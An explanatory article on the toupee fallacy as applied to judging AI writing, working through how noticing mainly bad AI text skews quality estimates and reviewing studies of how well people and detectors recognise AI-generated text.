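# The toupee fallacy in judging AI capability

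## What the toupee fallacy is, and how it applies to language models

The toupee fallacy is the mistake of judging a whole class of things by the members you notice, when the good ones go unnoticed. It takes its name from a claim about hairpieces: "All toupées look fake; I've never seen one that I couldn't tell was fake." The wording comes from *Toupée fallacy*, an undated article on the sceptics' wiki RationalWiki. People now accuse critics of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, of the same mistake, arguing that readers recognise the models' bad writing as a machine's but take the good writing for a person's.

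The second half of the toupee claim, that the speaker has never seen a toupee they couldn't identify, is true, but it would be true whatever toupees looked like. Suppose a hundred men in a town wear one. If ninety of the toupees are poor, the speaker spots ninety, and if ten are poor, the speaker spots ten. Either way, every toupee they spot looks fake, because looking fake is how they spot it. If all hundred are superb, the speaker spots none and can still honestly make the same claim. Since the claim holds in all three cases, it can't be evidence for one over the others.

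To learn about toupees in general, the speaker needs a way to identify wearers that doesn't depend on how their hair looks, such as seeing the wind lift a toupee or hearing about it from a barber. The RationalWiki article suggests examining realistic-looking hair to see whether any of it is false. That search could find a convincing toupee, so finding none would be some evidence that all toupees look fake.

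The conclusion may still be correct, even if the speaker has no good evidence for it. Another version of the RationalWiki article ends by conceding that there are "a lot of really bad toupees".

### Where the name comes from

The name "toupee fallacy" dates from August 2006 or earlier. That month, the presenters of the podcast The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe (*SGU Episode 56*, 2006) read out a letter from a listener, Laurel Kristick, about an argument over artificial nails. One woman had insisted that rich women, especially those with old money, never wear them, because she could always spot false nails and never saw any on the rich women she knew. Somebody in the group called this the toupee fallacy, after a man who had made the same claim about toupees.

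Rebecca Watson, one of the presenters, replied that she "always used to call that the toupee fallacy". Steven Novella, the host, thought the reasoning was circular and mentioned the dog that didn't bark, a Sherlock Holmes clue that consists of something not happening. Watson claimed that she could always spot breast implants, and Novella pointed out that this was the same fallacy.

According to *Logical Fallacies*, an undated list on the Skeptical Medicine site, people generally attribute the fallacy to Watson. The transcript only weakly supports that attribution. Watson had used the name before the episode, but so had someone in Kristick's discussion, and nobody seems to know who used it first.

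Kristick's letter also shows that people draw different conclusions from the same skewed sample. The woman in the argument about nails concluded that the rich don't wear false nails. The man with the toupees concluded that he could always spot one, and *Logical Fallacies* defines the error in those terms. The speaker in the RationalWiki sentence concludes that toupees are bad. All three conclusions turn up in talk about AI, often from the same person, who may believe that nobody in the office uses a chatbot, that they would know at once if anyone did, and that chatbots write badly. The conclusion about quality is the one that matters for judging what models can do.

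Reed's *Passability And The Toupée Fallacy* (2012) applied the name to a more serious subject. Natalie Reed, a transgender woman writing on Freethought Blogs, wasn't sure it was the proper name, but she liked it. She argued against the belief that transgender women never pass, meaning that strangers can always tell they are transgender. People who believe this count only the transgender women they recognize and assume the others are not transgender. Reed worried most about people deciding whether to transition, who look for examples, notice only the people who don't pass, and conclude that transition is bound to fail.

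She had made a version of the mistake herself. When she was considering transition in Olympia, Washington, the two trans women she knew of in town both had severe mental health problems, and she told a friend she had never met a sane one. She later realised that there had probably been many contented trans people around her, who were less visible partly because they were contented.

Reed's essay adds to the hairpiece joke by noting that people who pass often have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the missing cases aren't missing by accident. The same is true of employees who don't want their boss to know they used a chatbot. Reed also warns against treating passing as a merit. She considers it useful but mostly a matter of luck. How closely going unnoticed corresponds to quality varies by subject, and this matters a lot for AI.

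### Relatives and parallels

The toupee fallacy is one of several errors that arise when some process determines which cases an observer sees. In survivorship bias, the observer doesn't see the failures. Someone who studies only the companies still trading will overrate any strategy they share, because the companies that followed it and went bankrupt aren't counted. The reverse is called failure bias, a much rarer term. Here the observer misses the successes, often because part of succeeding is going unnoticed, as it is for a toupee. The RationalWiki article classes the toupee fallacy as survivorship bias, which is only loosely right because the missing cases are successes. The article also uses "silent evidence", a term from Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan* that covers missing cases of either kind.

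The toupee fallacy differs from hasty generalisation, in which the observer has seen too few cases and more would help. The toupee spotter notices only bad toupees, so seeing more cases increases their confidence without correcting the error. Someone who believes all swans are white would at least recognise a black swan as a counterexample, but the toupee spotter can see a good toupee every day without realising it is one.

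Film audiences have had the same dispute about computer-generated effects. Wong (2015), in *Why CG Sucks (Except It Doesn't)*, a video essay for RocketJump Film School, argued that people think all computer graphics look bad because they only notice the bad ones. Good effects serve the story, and viewers mistake them for photography. Studios have sometimes encouraged this mistake. *Top Gun: Maverick* had 2,400 visual effects shots, some of which gave jet planes a new skin, but Hogg (2024) reports in *What Do You Mean, No CGI?* that the filmmakers and the studio did not want to highlight them. *“No CGI” Is Really Just Invisible CGI*, a July 2026 post on the weblog kottke.org, lists *Oppenheimer*, *Dune* and *F1* among the films whose makers stress real cars and real stunts, although the credits name hundreds of people under visual effects. A doubtful viewer can check the credits to see whether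 a film used such effects, but most writing has no equivalent.

Listeners had a similar argument about mp3 files, which save space by discarding part of the recorded sound. A commenter under Mills's *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recalled that many people were sure they could tell mp3s from uncompressed files. They could hear the difference when the mp3 was poor, but when they couldn't, they assumed the file was uncompressed, so they never changed their minds. This is worse than ignoring good mp3s, because listeners credited the quality of each one to the uncompressed format.

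Audio files are easy to test. *The Differentiability of Audio Quality and Texture* (Huang, 2025) describes a double-blind experiment, published by Amandine Pras and colleagues in 2009, in which participants compared two versions of a musical excerpt in each trial. The thirteen trained listeners preferred CD quality to mp3s at up to 192 kilobits per second. At 256 and above, by Huang's account, there was no perceptible difference. Thirteen people is a small panel, and a larger one might have heard a difference at the higher rates. Even so, the experiment distinguished the mp3s that deserved their bad reputation from those that didn't, which people had failed to do in years of confident listening.

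### The version about language models

Applied to AI writing, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone uses a model to write a report, a message or a review, and sends it out unlabelled. Readers have no direct knowledge of its provenance, that is, of who or what actually made it.
2. Readers recognise some of the poor output. It may be vague or padded, or it may contain tells, features such as stock phrases by which people recognise AI text.
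3. Good output passes. Readers credit it to the person who sent it. Each such case is a miss.
4. An observer looks back over all the AI writing they remember, finds that nearly all of it was poor, and concludes that models write badly.

*A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* makes this point by saying that AI writing is often bad and often isn't, but "you only ever notice when it's done lazily".

Readers also mistake some human writing for AI output. Many people write dull, formulaic prose without any help, and a reader who attributes it to AI will remember it as another example of bad machine writing. This adds to the bias that comes from crediting people with some of the models' good writing.

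The step most open to challenge is the assumption that readers recognise poor output more readily than good. With toupees this is nearly true by definition, since a toupee is mostly meant to look real. The mp3 case is similar, since an mp3 that nobody can tell from the original is just as good to listen to. But a memo can be clear, correct and useful while containing every known tell, and one with all its figures wrong can pass for human work. If tells were equally common in good and bad writing, readers would recognise the same share of each, and the output they noticed would be a fair sample. So "only ever" in *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* is too strong as a general rule. How far an observer's judgment is skewed depends on how much likelier they are to recognise bad output than good, which has to be measured.

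In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post, the analyst djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. People who judge AI by the clumsy emails they receive would be unlikely to guess that it can do this work.

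A hiring manager might read hundreds of cover letters, recognise many of the bad ones as a chatbot's work, and say that chatbots are bad at writing them.

If the manager means that a chatbot cannot write a good letter, the claim is about capability, or what a model can produce under good conditions. A single good letter written by a chatbot refutes it. The fallacy is most harmful here because it can lead the manager to conclude that a model can't do something it can. The manager may already have put good chatbot-written letters in the "invite to interview" pile, believing the applicants wrote them. The bad letters are also weak evidence about capability, because nobody knows whether the conditions were good. Some applicants may have typed one line and pasted in whatever came back.

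The manager might instead mean that chatbots usually fail at the task, which is a claim about reliability, or how often a model succeeds at a stated task under stated conditions. Suppose a particular model, given the applicant's full CV and the job advertisement, writes a letter worth shortlisting 80 times in 100. The manager couldn't work out that rate from the inbox, even with a complete list of which letters were AI-made, because the inbox doesn't show which model each applicant used, what they asked for, or how many drafts they threw away. Any estimate would therefore lack a proper count of attempts, and noticing mainly the failures would also bias it.

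Typical output is the quality of what people actually send with a model's help, so it depends on the users as well as the model. Perhaps only 40 in 100 of those letters are any good, because so many applicants used a one-line prompt. The letters the manager receives are at least the right evidence for judging typical output. The fallacy makes the estimate too low, maybe 10 in 100 instead of 40, but this is an error of degree. If nearly all the letters really are poor, the manager will be roughly right.

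*LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, another LessWrong post, describes how its author tells their girlfriend every evening about the AI-written text they came across that day. These examples include blog posts, press releases, messages from co-workers and at least one keynote speech by the chief executive of a technology company. The author says they are drawing no conclusion about the models' general capabilities, only about their prose. The tally is pretty good evidence that a lot of unlabelled AI text is in circulation, since misses can only make it an undercount, though false alarms would inflate it. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the prose, because it leaves out any AI text good enough to escape the author's notice.

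## How noticing mainly failures distorts an estimate

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the error that comes from recognising bad AI writing more readily than good. Suppose that G good AI texts and B bad ones reach the reader. The recognition rate is the share of AI texts of a given quality that the reader correctly takes to be AI-made. If that rate is r for good texts and s for bad ones, the reader notices G × r good texts and B × s bad ones. Dividing the good count by the bad count gives the odds in the reader's tally:

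observed odds of good to bad = true odds × (recognition rate of good output ÷ recognition rate of bad output)

The rates at which a reader recognises good and bad AI texts distort the estimate only through their ratio. If 700 of 1,000 AI texts are good, a reader who recognises just 5% of the good ones and 5% of the bad will notice 35 good texts and 15 bad, and correctly estimate the good share at 70%. With only 50 cases, chance could move the estimate several points either way, but it would not be consistently too low. A reader who recognises half of the good texts and 98% of the bad is far better at spotting AI, but will count 350 good texts and 294 bad and estimate the good share at only 54%.

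The toupee spotter's recognition rate for good toupees is zero, so their observed odds are zero too, whatever the true odds.

### A thousand texts

Now suppose a reader of the same 1,000 texts recognises 10% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones as AI-written. The reader counts 70 good texts and 240 bad, and so estimates that 23% of AI texts are good. They graded all 310 correctly, but the estimate is too low because it leaves out the 690 AI texts they mistook for human work, 630 of which were good.

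This reader is eight times as likely to recognise a bad AI text as a good one. The table shows what share of AI texts a reader would think is good, for filters of different strengths.

| How much likelier the reader is to recognise bad output | True good share 50% | True good share 70% | True good share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 54% | 82% |
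| Four times | 20% | 37% | 69% |
| Eight times | 11% | 23% | 53% |

If readers recognise bad AI texts eight times as often as good ones, a model that writes well 90% of the time will seem to do so only about half the time. The formula also allows for the opposite error. A reader who has grown suspicious of polished prose might recognise good AI texts twice as often as bad ones, and would then estimate the share of good texts at 82% when it is really 70%.

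The tally so far excludes false alarms, which are human texts that the reader mistakes for AI output. Suppose the same reader also receives 1,000 human texts, 700 of them good as before, and mistakes 2% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones for AI output. This adds 14 good texts and 60 bad ones to the tally, for a total of 84 good and 300 bad. The perceived good share falls from 23% to 22%.

That is a small change, because the false alarms are about as bad on average as the AI texts the reader had already noticed. They distort the comparison with people more. The texts the reader takes to be human consist of 686 good and 240 bad texts that people wrote, plus 630 good and 60 bad AI texts that the reader missed. That makes 1,316 good texts out of 1,616, or 81%. The reader therefore believes that people write well 81% of the time and AI 22% of the time, when both actually do so 70% of the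 time.

### When improvement looks like decline

A model's reputation can worsen even as the model improves. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI texts are good, and that readers recognise 30% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones as AI-written. They notice 150 good texts and 400 bad ones, so if they judge by what they notice, they estimate that 27% of AI texts are good. Later, 90% of 1,000 AI texts are good, but the good ones are harder to tell from human work. Readers now recognise only 2% of the good texts and still recognise 80% of the bad ones. They notice 18 good texts and 80 bad ones, and their estimate falls to 18%.

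The true odds of good to bad output rose ninefold, from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, but the ratio of the recognition rates fell fifteenfold, from 0.375 to 0.025, which outweighed the gain. Whether real models have followed this path depends on how recognition rates have changed. If better models' bad output also became harder to recognize, the ratio might hardly change, and readers would see the improvement.

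Readers who counted failures would at least see the number drop from 400 to 80 in this example. Growth in use can remove that sign of improvement too. If the number of texts rises from 1,000 to 10,000 over the same period, readers notice 800 failures where they used to notice 400. They would be right that there is more bad AI writing, since the number of bad texts has doubled from 500 to 1,000. But the number of good texts has risen from 500 to 9,000, and readers recognise 180 of those.

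People seem inclined to rely on raw counts like these. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review of research on judgement, cites experiments by William Estes with simulated opinion polls, in which people remembered outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. Turning a count into a proportion also requires keeping track of the times the event didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. A colleague's embarrassing chatbot email is easy to remember, but few people keep a record of the ones that caused no trouble.

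### Why experience does not correct it

Reading more texts makes the reader more confident in the same wrong estimate. If the reader who counted 70 good texts and 240 bad ones treated them as a random sample, the usual formula would give a 95% margin of error of about five points, or a range of 18% to 27%. With ten times as many texts, the range would narrow to between 21% and 24%. The true share of good texts, 70%, is far outside both ranges. The margin of error measures only random sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias from the filter does not shrink.

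Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox, and surveys of Covid-19 vaccination provide examples. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two American surveys, each with more than 10,000 respondents, with official vaccination records. In March 2021 one overestimated state-level uptake by 16 percentage points and the other by 9. The paper sums up the paradox as "the larger the data size, the surer we fool ourselves". In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, while one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14%. The larger survey's size didn't make it accurate, but the two surveys recruited people differently, so the comparison doesn't show that size made it worse.

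Vaccination records exposed the surveys' errors, but readers of AI text seldom learn of their misses, since the senders tend to keep quiet.

In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth built a model of how people keep great confidence in poor judgement, with missing feedback as a central part. Their later review gives the example of job applicants. An employer sees how well the people they hire do, but not how well the people they reject would have done. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would do well in the job, and the employer hires 20 by a method no better than drawing lots. About 16 of the 20 will do well, and the employer may credit their own judgement. They never learn that about 64 of the people they rejected would also have done well. If the firm also trains its recruits, their results improve and the hiring looks even better. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people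 could learn to be overconfident in this way.

The reader of AI text is in much the same position. In the example with false alarms, the reader suspected 384 texts, and 310 of them were AI-made. If they challenged every sender and all answered honestly, they would be right about four times in five. They could reasonably be proud of that, but they would learn nothing about the 690 AI texts they never suspected. Someone who abandons a chatbot after one bad answer similarly cuts off feedback, since they won't see what it would have done next.

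Three experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support constructivist coding, the idea that people who never learn how a case turned out tend to store it in memory with the outcome they thought most likely. By that account, a reader who mistakes a good AI text for a person's work fails to count it as AI writing and later remembers it as another example of good human writing, with no memory that this was a guess. A real reader's memory could produce the 81% figure for human writing in this way.

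Giving people the missing feedback helps. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant judged 17 pairs. Those who were told the right answer after every pair improved, and got 65% right overall. Those who got no feedback until the end didn't improve, and got 55% right. Several of them were consistently wrong, probably because they had a mistaken idea of what AI text looks like and no feedback to correct it.

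People with and without feedback were equally confident on average. But those without feedback were wrong more often than right on the answers they felt surest of, while those with feedback did well when they were highly confident. Milička and colleagues tested whether people could spot AI text, not how good they thought it was, so the experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that practice alone may not improve recognition, and that a reader's certainty can be a poor guide to accuracy.

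### Whether people allow for a filter they know about

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested whether people discount a sample when they know it is skewed, using the founders of "unicorns", startups valued at more than a billion dollars. They registered the design and analysis in advance.

One group of participants saw five unicorns, each with the name of a founder who had finished college. A second group saw the same five companies with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. The first two groups could see the same companies because many startups have one founder of each kind. Spotify, for example, was founded by Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who didn't. The introduction told people in these two groups that plenty of unicorns had the opposite kind of founder, and they had to answer questions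 confirming that they understood how one-sided their examples were. Of the 1,650 participants, the researchers kept only the 1,317 who passed all the checks.

Participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, and would win a dollar if that person's company became a unicorn. They knew that the founders would come from a representative database that left out the examples. Among people who had seen no examples, 47% bet on the graduate, and people who had seen examples but gave them no weight should have bet the same way. Instead, 87% of those who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts, a gap of 55 percentage points.

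In the graduate group, 85% of participants said they were at least "fairly confident", as did 78% in the dropout group. Many also gave reasons, although the experimenters had offered none. Some wrote that graduating takes persistence, and others that dropouts are more creative.

The either-or bet may exaggerate the effect, since a slight change of mind can switch it. The confidence ratings suggest this doesn't explain most of the gap. Lifchits and colleagues don't claim the result holds outside success stories, though they suspect it does in many other social judgements. Still, their participants had an easier task than a reader of AI text. They knew which cases were missing, had just confirmed it, and only had to ignore five names.

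A laboratory experiment with coloured balls comes closer to the arithmetic of the toupee fallacy. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each student a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls and put them back. It displayed every red ball it drew but, on average, only one in ten of the blue balls. The student then guessed how many of the 100 were red, and could win ten euros for a correct guess.

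If red stands for bad output and blue for good, this is a tenfold filter, so it multiplies the odds of red to blue by ten. An urn with 10 red balls has odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, so about 53% of the balls on the screen are red. With 40 red balls in the urn, about 87% are red. Anyone who treats the display as a fair sample will tend to guess 60, whichever urn they have.

Knowing the exact rule removed the bias. Students who knew it guessed 60 in 31% of rounds, close to the one urn in three that had 60 red balls. A general warning did little good. Students who knew only that some draws were missing from the screen guessed 60 in 53% of rounds, which was not significantly different from the 57% for students who had no warning.

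Both groups without the rule got worse over the ten rounds but grew more confident, and they were as confident as the students who knew the rule. They should have been suspicious, because the screen often showed almost nothing but red balls and they knew that no urn had more than 60. Students with more statistics training were just as prone to the error, and the more reflective students, who applied the face-value method more consistently, were somewhat more prone to it.

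Even knowing the exact rule by which examples were selected doesn't always help people correct an estimate. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then displayed all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added others only if needed to bring the display up to three.

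Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Although everyone had passed a test on how the computer chose what to display, many people averaged only the visible numbers. Many others made the full correction, and few consistently made a partial one. A simple on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of the missing numbers.

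Enke also found that more complicated numbers led to more neglect, even when the missing ones were no harder to work out. This may be why the students with the urns did better, since their rule was simple to apply. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found similar neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's results, and it harmed players more when those other people were more sophisticated. Skilled investors choose better projects, so the projects others see are a more flattering sample. Skilled chatbot users could instead make the sample that a reader notices less flattering, if they are the ones who produce good text and remove the tells.

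A reader who knows about the toupee fallacy is therefore in roughly the same position as the students who got the vague warning. Both know that something is missing, but not how much.

### Correcting the tally

If the reader does know how much is missing, the estimate is easy to correct with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each case as one divided by its chance of entering the sample. A good AI text that had a 10% chance of being noticed counts as ten texts, since nine others like it probably went unnoticed. A bad text with an 80% chance counts as one and a quarter. The 70 good texts become 700 and the 240 bad ones become 300, which brings the estimated share of good texts back to 70%.

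Opinion pollsters use this method when they deliberately interview extra people from a small group. They can do so because they set each person's chance of being interviewed. A reader has to guess the chance of noticing an AI text, and a wrong guess makes the corrected share wrong. If the reader thinks they recognise 20% of good AI texts when the truth is 10%, the 70 become 350 and the corrected share is 54%. If they think they recognise 5%, the 70 become 1,400 and the share is 82%. The tally is the same in every case, so the reader can't use it to check the guess.

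To measure the rates, the reader would need a set of texts known to be written by AI, including ones they would have missed. With such a set, they could grade the texts directly, without any weighting. The measured rates would still help correct a larger tally if the reader, the models and the kind of writing were much the same.

Weighting works only if every case in the tally belongs there, so the reader would first have to subtract the 74 false alarms, which were human texts. This requires another pair of rates.

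The method also breaks down when the chance of noticing good output is very small. Suppose the reader recognises one good AI text in a thousand. Out of 700, they will recognise none about half the time, and the estimated good share will be 0%. If they recognise one, it counts as 1,000 and the estimate rises to 77%. If they recognise two, they count as 2,000 and the estimate rises to 87%. When the chance is exactly zero, there is never anything to weight, and the tally is the same however many good texts are in circulation.

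A reader who doesn't know how often they recognise good and bad AI texts can still work out how large the gap between those rates would have to be to overturn their conclusion. A reader who has counted 70 good AI texts and 240 bad ones, with no false alarms, has found about 3.4 bad texts for every good one. If they are more than 3.4 times as likely to recognise a bad AI text as a good one, then most of the AI texts they received were good.

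## How well people recognise AI output

Few researchers have measured people's recognition rates for good and bad AI texts separately. Most report accuracy, the share of all texts, human and AI, that people attribute to the right source. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will score about 50%.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, reported that people could not reliably tell them apart. Six, with 916 participants, reported that they could, and the other seven had no clear conclusion. People did best with voices, for which all three estimates of accuracy were significantly above 50%. Only 2 of the 24 estimates for text were. In one of those two, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time.

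The count of 2 in 24 probably understates what people can do. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one read. By that method, a result from two or three raters can't be significantly above 50% even if they get every answer right, and in two of the reviewed studies a pair of raters made almost no mistakes. In another, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI excerpts and 64% of human ones, and by Ramos's method that result wasn't significantly above 50% either. Ramos also searched only Scopus and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. The studies differed too much in design for Ramos to combine them into a single estimate.

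Most accuracy figures are modest. Accuracy averaged 58% in the studies of application statements, essays and academic manuscripts, which readers use to judge the writer. Some people do worse than random guessing. Twenty university instructors had only a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation.

Being bad at recognising AI text doesn't by itself make people underrate AI. Someone who tossed a coin for every text would still flag a representative sample of the AI ones, along with a lot of human writing.

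### When nobody mentions AI

Participants in detection experiments usually know that some of the material is AI-made. In a 2026 experiment that Ramos reviews, Kober, Streit and Wood compared participants who knew this with participants who didn't. Participants chatted by text, sometimes with an AI and sometimes with a human experimenter, and then tried to say which was which. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, which is the other text estimate significantly above 50%. Those who didn't know were right 52% of the time. Ramos lists only 21 participants, all women, so either figure could easily be off by 15 points or more.

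Everyday reading is more like the uninformed condition. A colleague's message or a restaurant review comes with no warning that AI may have written it. Even the uninformed participants were eventually asked whether AI had written the text, while an ordinary reader may never consider it. Laboratory accuracy therefore probably overstates how often people recognise AI writing in daily life, although readers in 2026 are likely to be more alert to it than Kober's uninformed group.

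The warning may have helped so much because this was a conversation, where a suspicious person can test their partner with an odd question, which isn't possible with a written text. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that explicit warnings did not significantly improve detection in experiments with written texts that Köbis and Mossink published in 2021.

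People also read quickly, and may judge less accurately when they do. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to judge the origin of news fragments written by people or by seven language models. Judgements made within 34 seconds, the median time, were right 48% of the time, and slower ones 56%. They call the difference exploratory because their analysis didn't account for each person making several judgements. Participants more familiar with fake news were more suspicious of the texts but hardly any more accurate.

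### Readers who know the signs

Some people are far better at recognising AI output. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and half were written by AI. The researchers generated each AI article by giving a model the title, subtitle, length and publication of a real one. The freelancers labelled each article, highlighted the passages behind their decision and wrote a paragraph explaining it, which is much more effort than most readers make.

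Four of the nine freelancers never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, these four recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as AI (their false positive rate). They could barely tell the two apart, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. About 48% of the articles they labelled as AI were written by people, so any opinion of AI writing they formed from those articles would be based almost half on human writing.

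The other five people often used language models for work such as editing and copywriting. On the same articles, they recognised 93% of the AI ones and mistook 4% of the human ones for AI, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once, on an AI article they judged to be human.

The experts relied heavily on words that models overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic structures, including vaguely optimistic conclusions, and considered how original the article was. The non-users looked for the wrong signs. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models do.

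Russell and colleagues noticed that one freelancer, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect at recognising it, then recruited four more experts with similar backgrounds. All four did well, but five people are too few to show that most frequent users would. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, 2024 models that are far behind those of late 2026. In some rounds, the researchers made the task harder by paraphrasing the AI articles or "humanising" them (trying to remove the signs of AI), but the experts' majority vote remained accurate.

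Individual experts were less dependable. One recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the humanised ones. This reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another, who had never used Claude, labelled 30% of the human articles as AI in the round with Claude's articles. People normally read alone, so these results are a better guide to everyday judgements than the vote of five.

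An expert who recognises 93% of AI texts can't be far wrong about their overall quality. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 AI texts are good, and that the 70 texts the expert misses are all good. The expert then counts 630 good texts and 300 bad ones, and estimates that 68% are good when the true share is 70%. The expert who recognised 17% could be far wrong, because the 170 texts they would recognise could all be bad.

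Experience of reading applications isn't enough to make someone good at spotting AI-written ones. *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested two people who rate applicants to a doctoral programme in physical therapy. They identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and seldom disagreed. In *Death of the Personal Statement* (Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), 17 people who read medical school applications were tested on 309 essays and were only 56% accurate. ChatGPT wrote the AI essays in that trial from summaries of real applicants' essays. The summaries gave it real experiences to write about, which may have made its essays harder to spot.

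### Automatic detectors

The best detection programs are now more consistent than almost any human reader. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, and three others on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching AI passages from each of four models. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial ties to the companies involved. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed no more than 2% of the AI passages from any model in any genre. It still worked on text that had been through StealthGPT, a tool for evading detectors.

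Not every detector is this good. GPTZero, another commercial product, missed up to 7% of AI passages in some genres, and an older open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages as AI, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off score that worked best for each detector on these same passages, which makes them all look more accurate than they are. On medium and long passages, though, Pangram also made almost no errors when the cut-offs were set in other ways.

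General-purpose models have since caught up with the specialised detectors. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors. In December, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, on 36,427 documents. Each model received one document at a time, with a simple prompt and no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's latest version each recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

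One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, although the finding that cheaper general models can match Pangram does not favour the company. The models have improved quickly. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Human drafts that AI has rewritten or polished are harder for the models to recognise. The leading models identified roughly 80% of these, but some of the edits were so light that it is debatable whether the result counts as AI writing.

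Most AI text that people mistake for human work still contains detectable signs of its origin. A detector that recognises 97% of AI texts gives a much more representative sample of them than a typical reader does, which is why researchers use detectors to audit what people publish. If 70% of AI texts were good, and every one the detector missed was good, 69% of the texts it recognised would still be good.

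AI detectors do well on only some kinds of text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages the models wrote from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. Pangram flagged only 3% of the resulting passages, and in blind comparisons readers preferred them to the work of trained human writers. Anyone who used that version of Pangram to collect AI fiction would have missed nearly all of the best examples.

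### Whether people recognise poor quality or only tells

Russell's experts used two kinds of clues. Some were word choices, such as "crucial" and "testament", which can appear in good and bad articles alike. Others were faults, such as a lack of originality, and a reader who relies on that clue will tend to miss the AI articles that are original.

Researchers can only find out how much recognition depends on quality by measuring both on the same AI works. Few have done so, and most of the works they used came from models that are now two or more years old.

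The largest study, *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), analysed a 2024 test by the blog Astral Codex Ten in which 11,123 people were asked to judge whether each of 50 pictures was human or AI-made and to name a favourite. People whose favourite was an AI picture recognised it as AI only 32% of the time, while other people recognised the same pictures 54% of the time. The effect was about as strong for human-made pictures, so it wasn't just due to art lovers recognising real paintings. It also remained among participants who had never seen any of the pictures before.

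If 70% of AI texts were good, and a reader was 1.7 times as likely to recognise a bad one as a good one (the ratio of 54% to 32%), the reader would estimate that 58% were good, judging only by the AI texts they recognised. The comparison is rough, because a picture that isn't someone's favourite isn't necessarily bad.

The people who most disliked AI art judged 64% of the pictures correctly overall, compared with 60% for its greatest enthusiasts. But when their favourite picture was AI-made, the critics recognised it only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the enthusiasts. Some of this gap arose because the critics chose AI pictures that looked human to everybody. In all, 37% of the critics liked an AI picture best and believed a person had made it, so taking the test would have given them no reason to think better of AI art.

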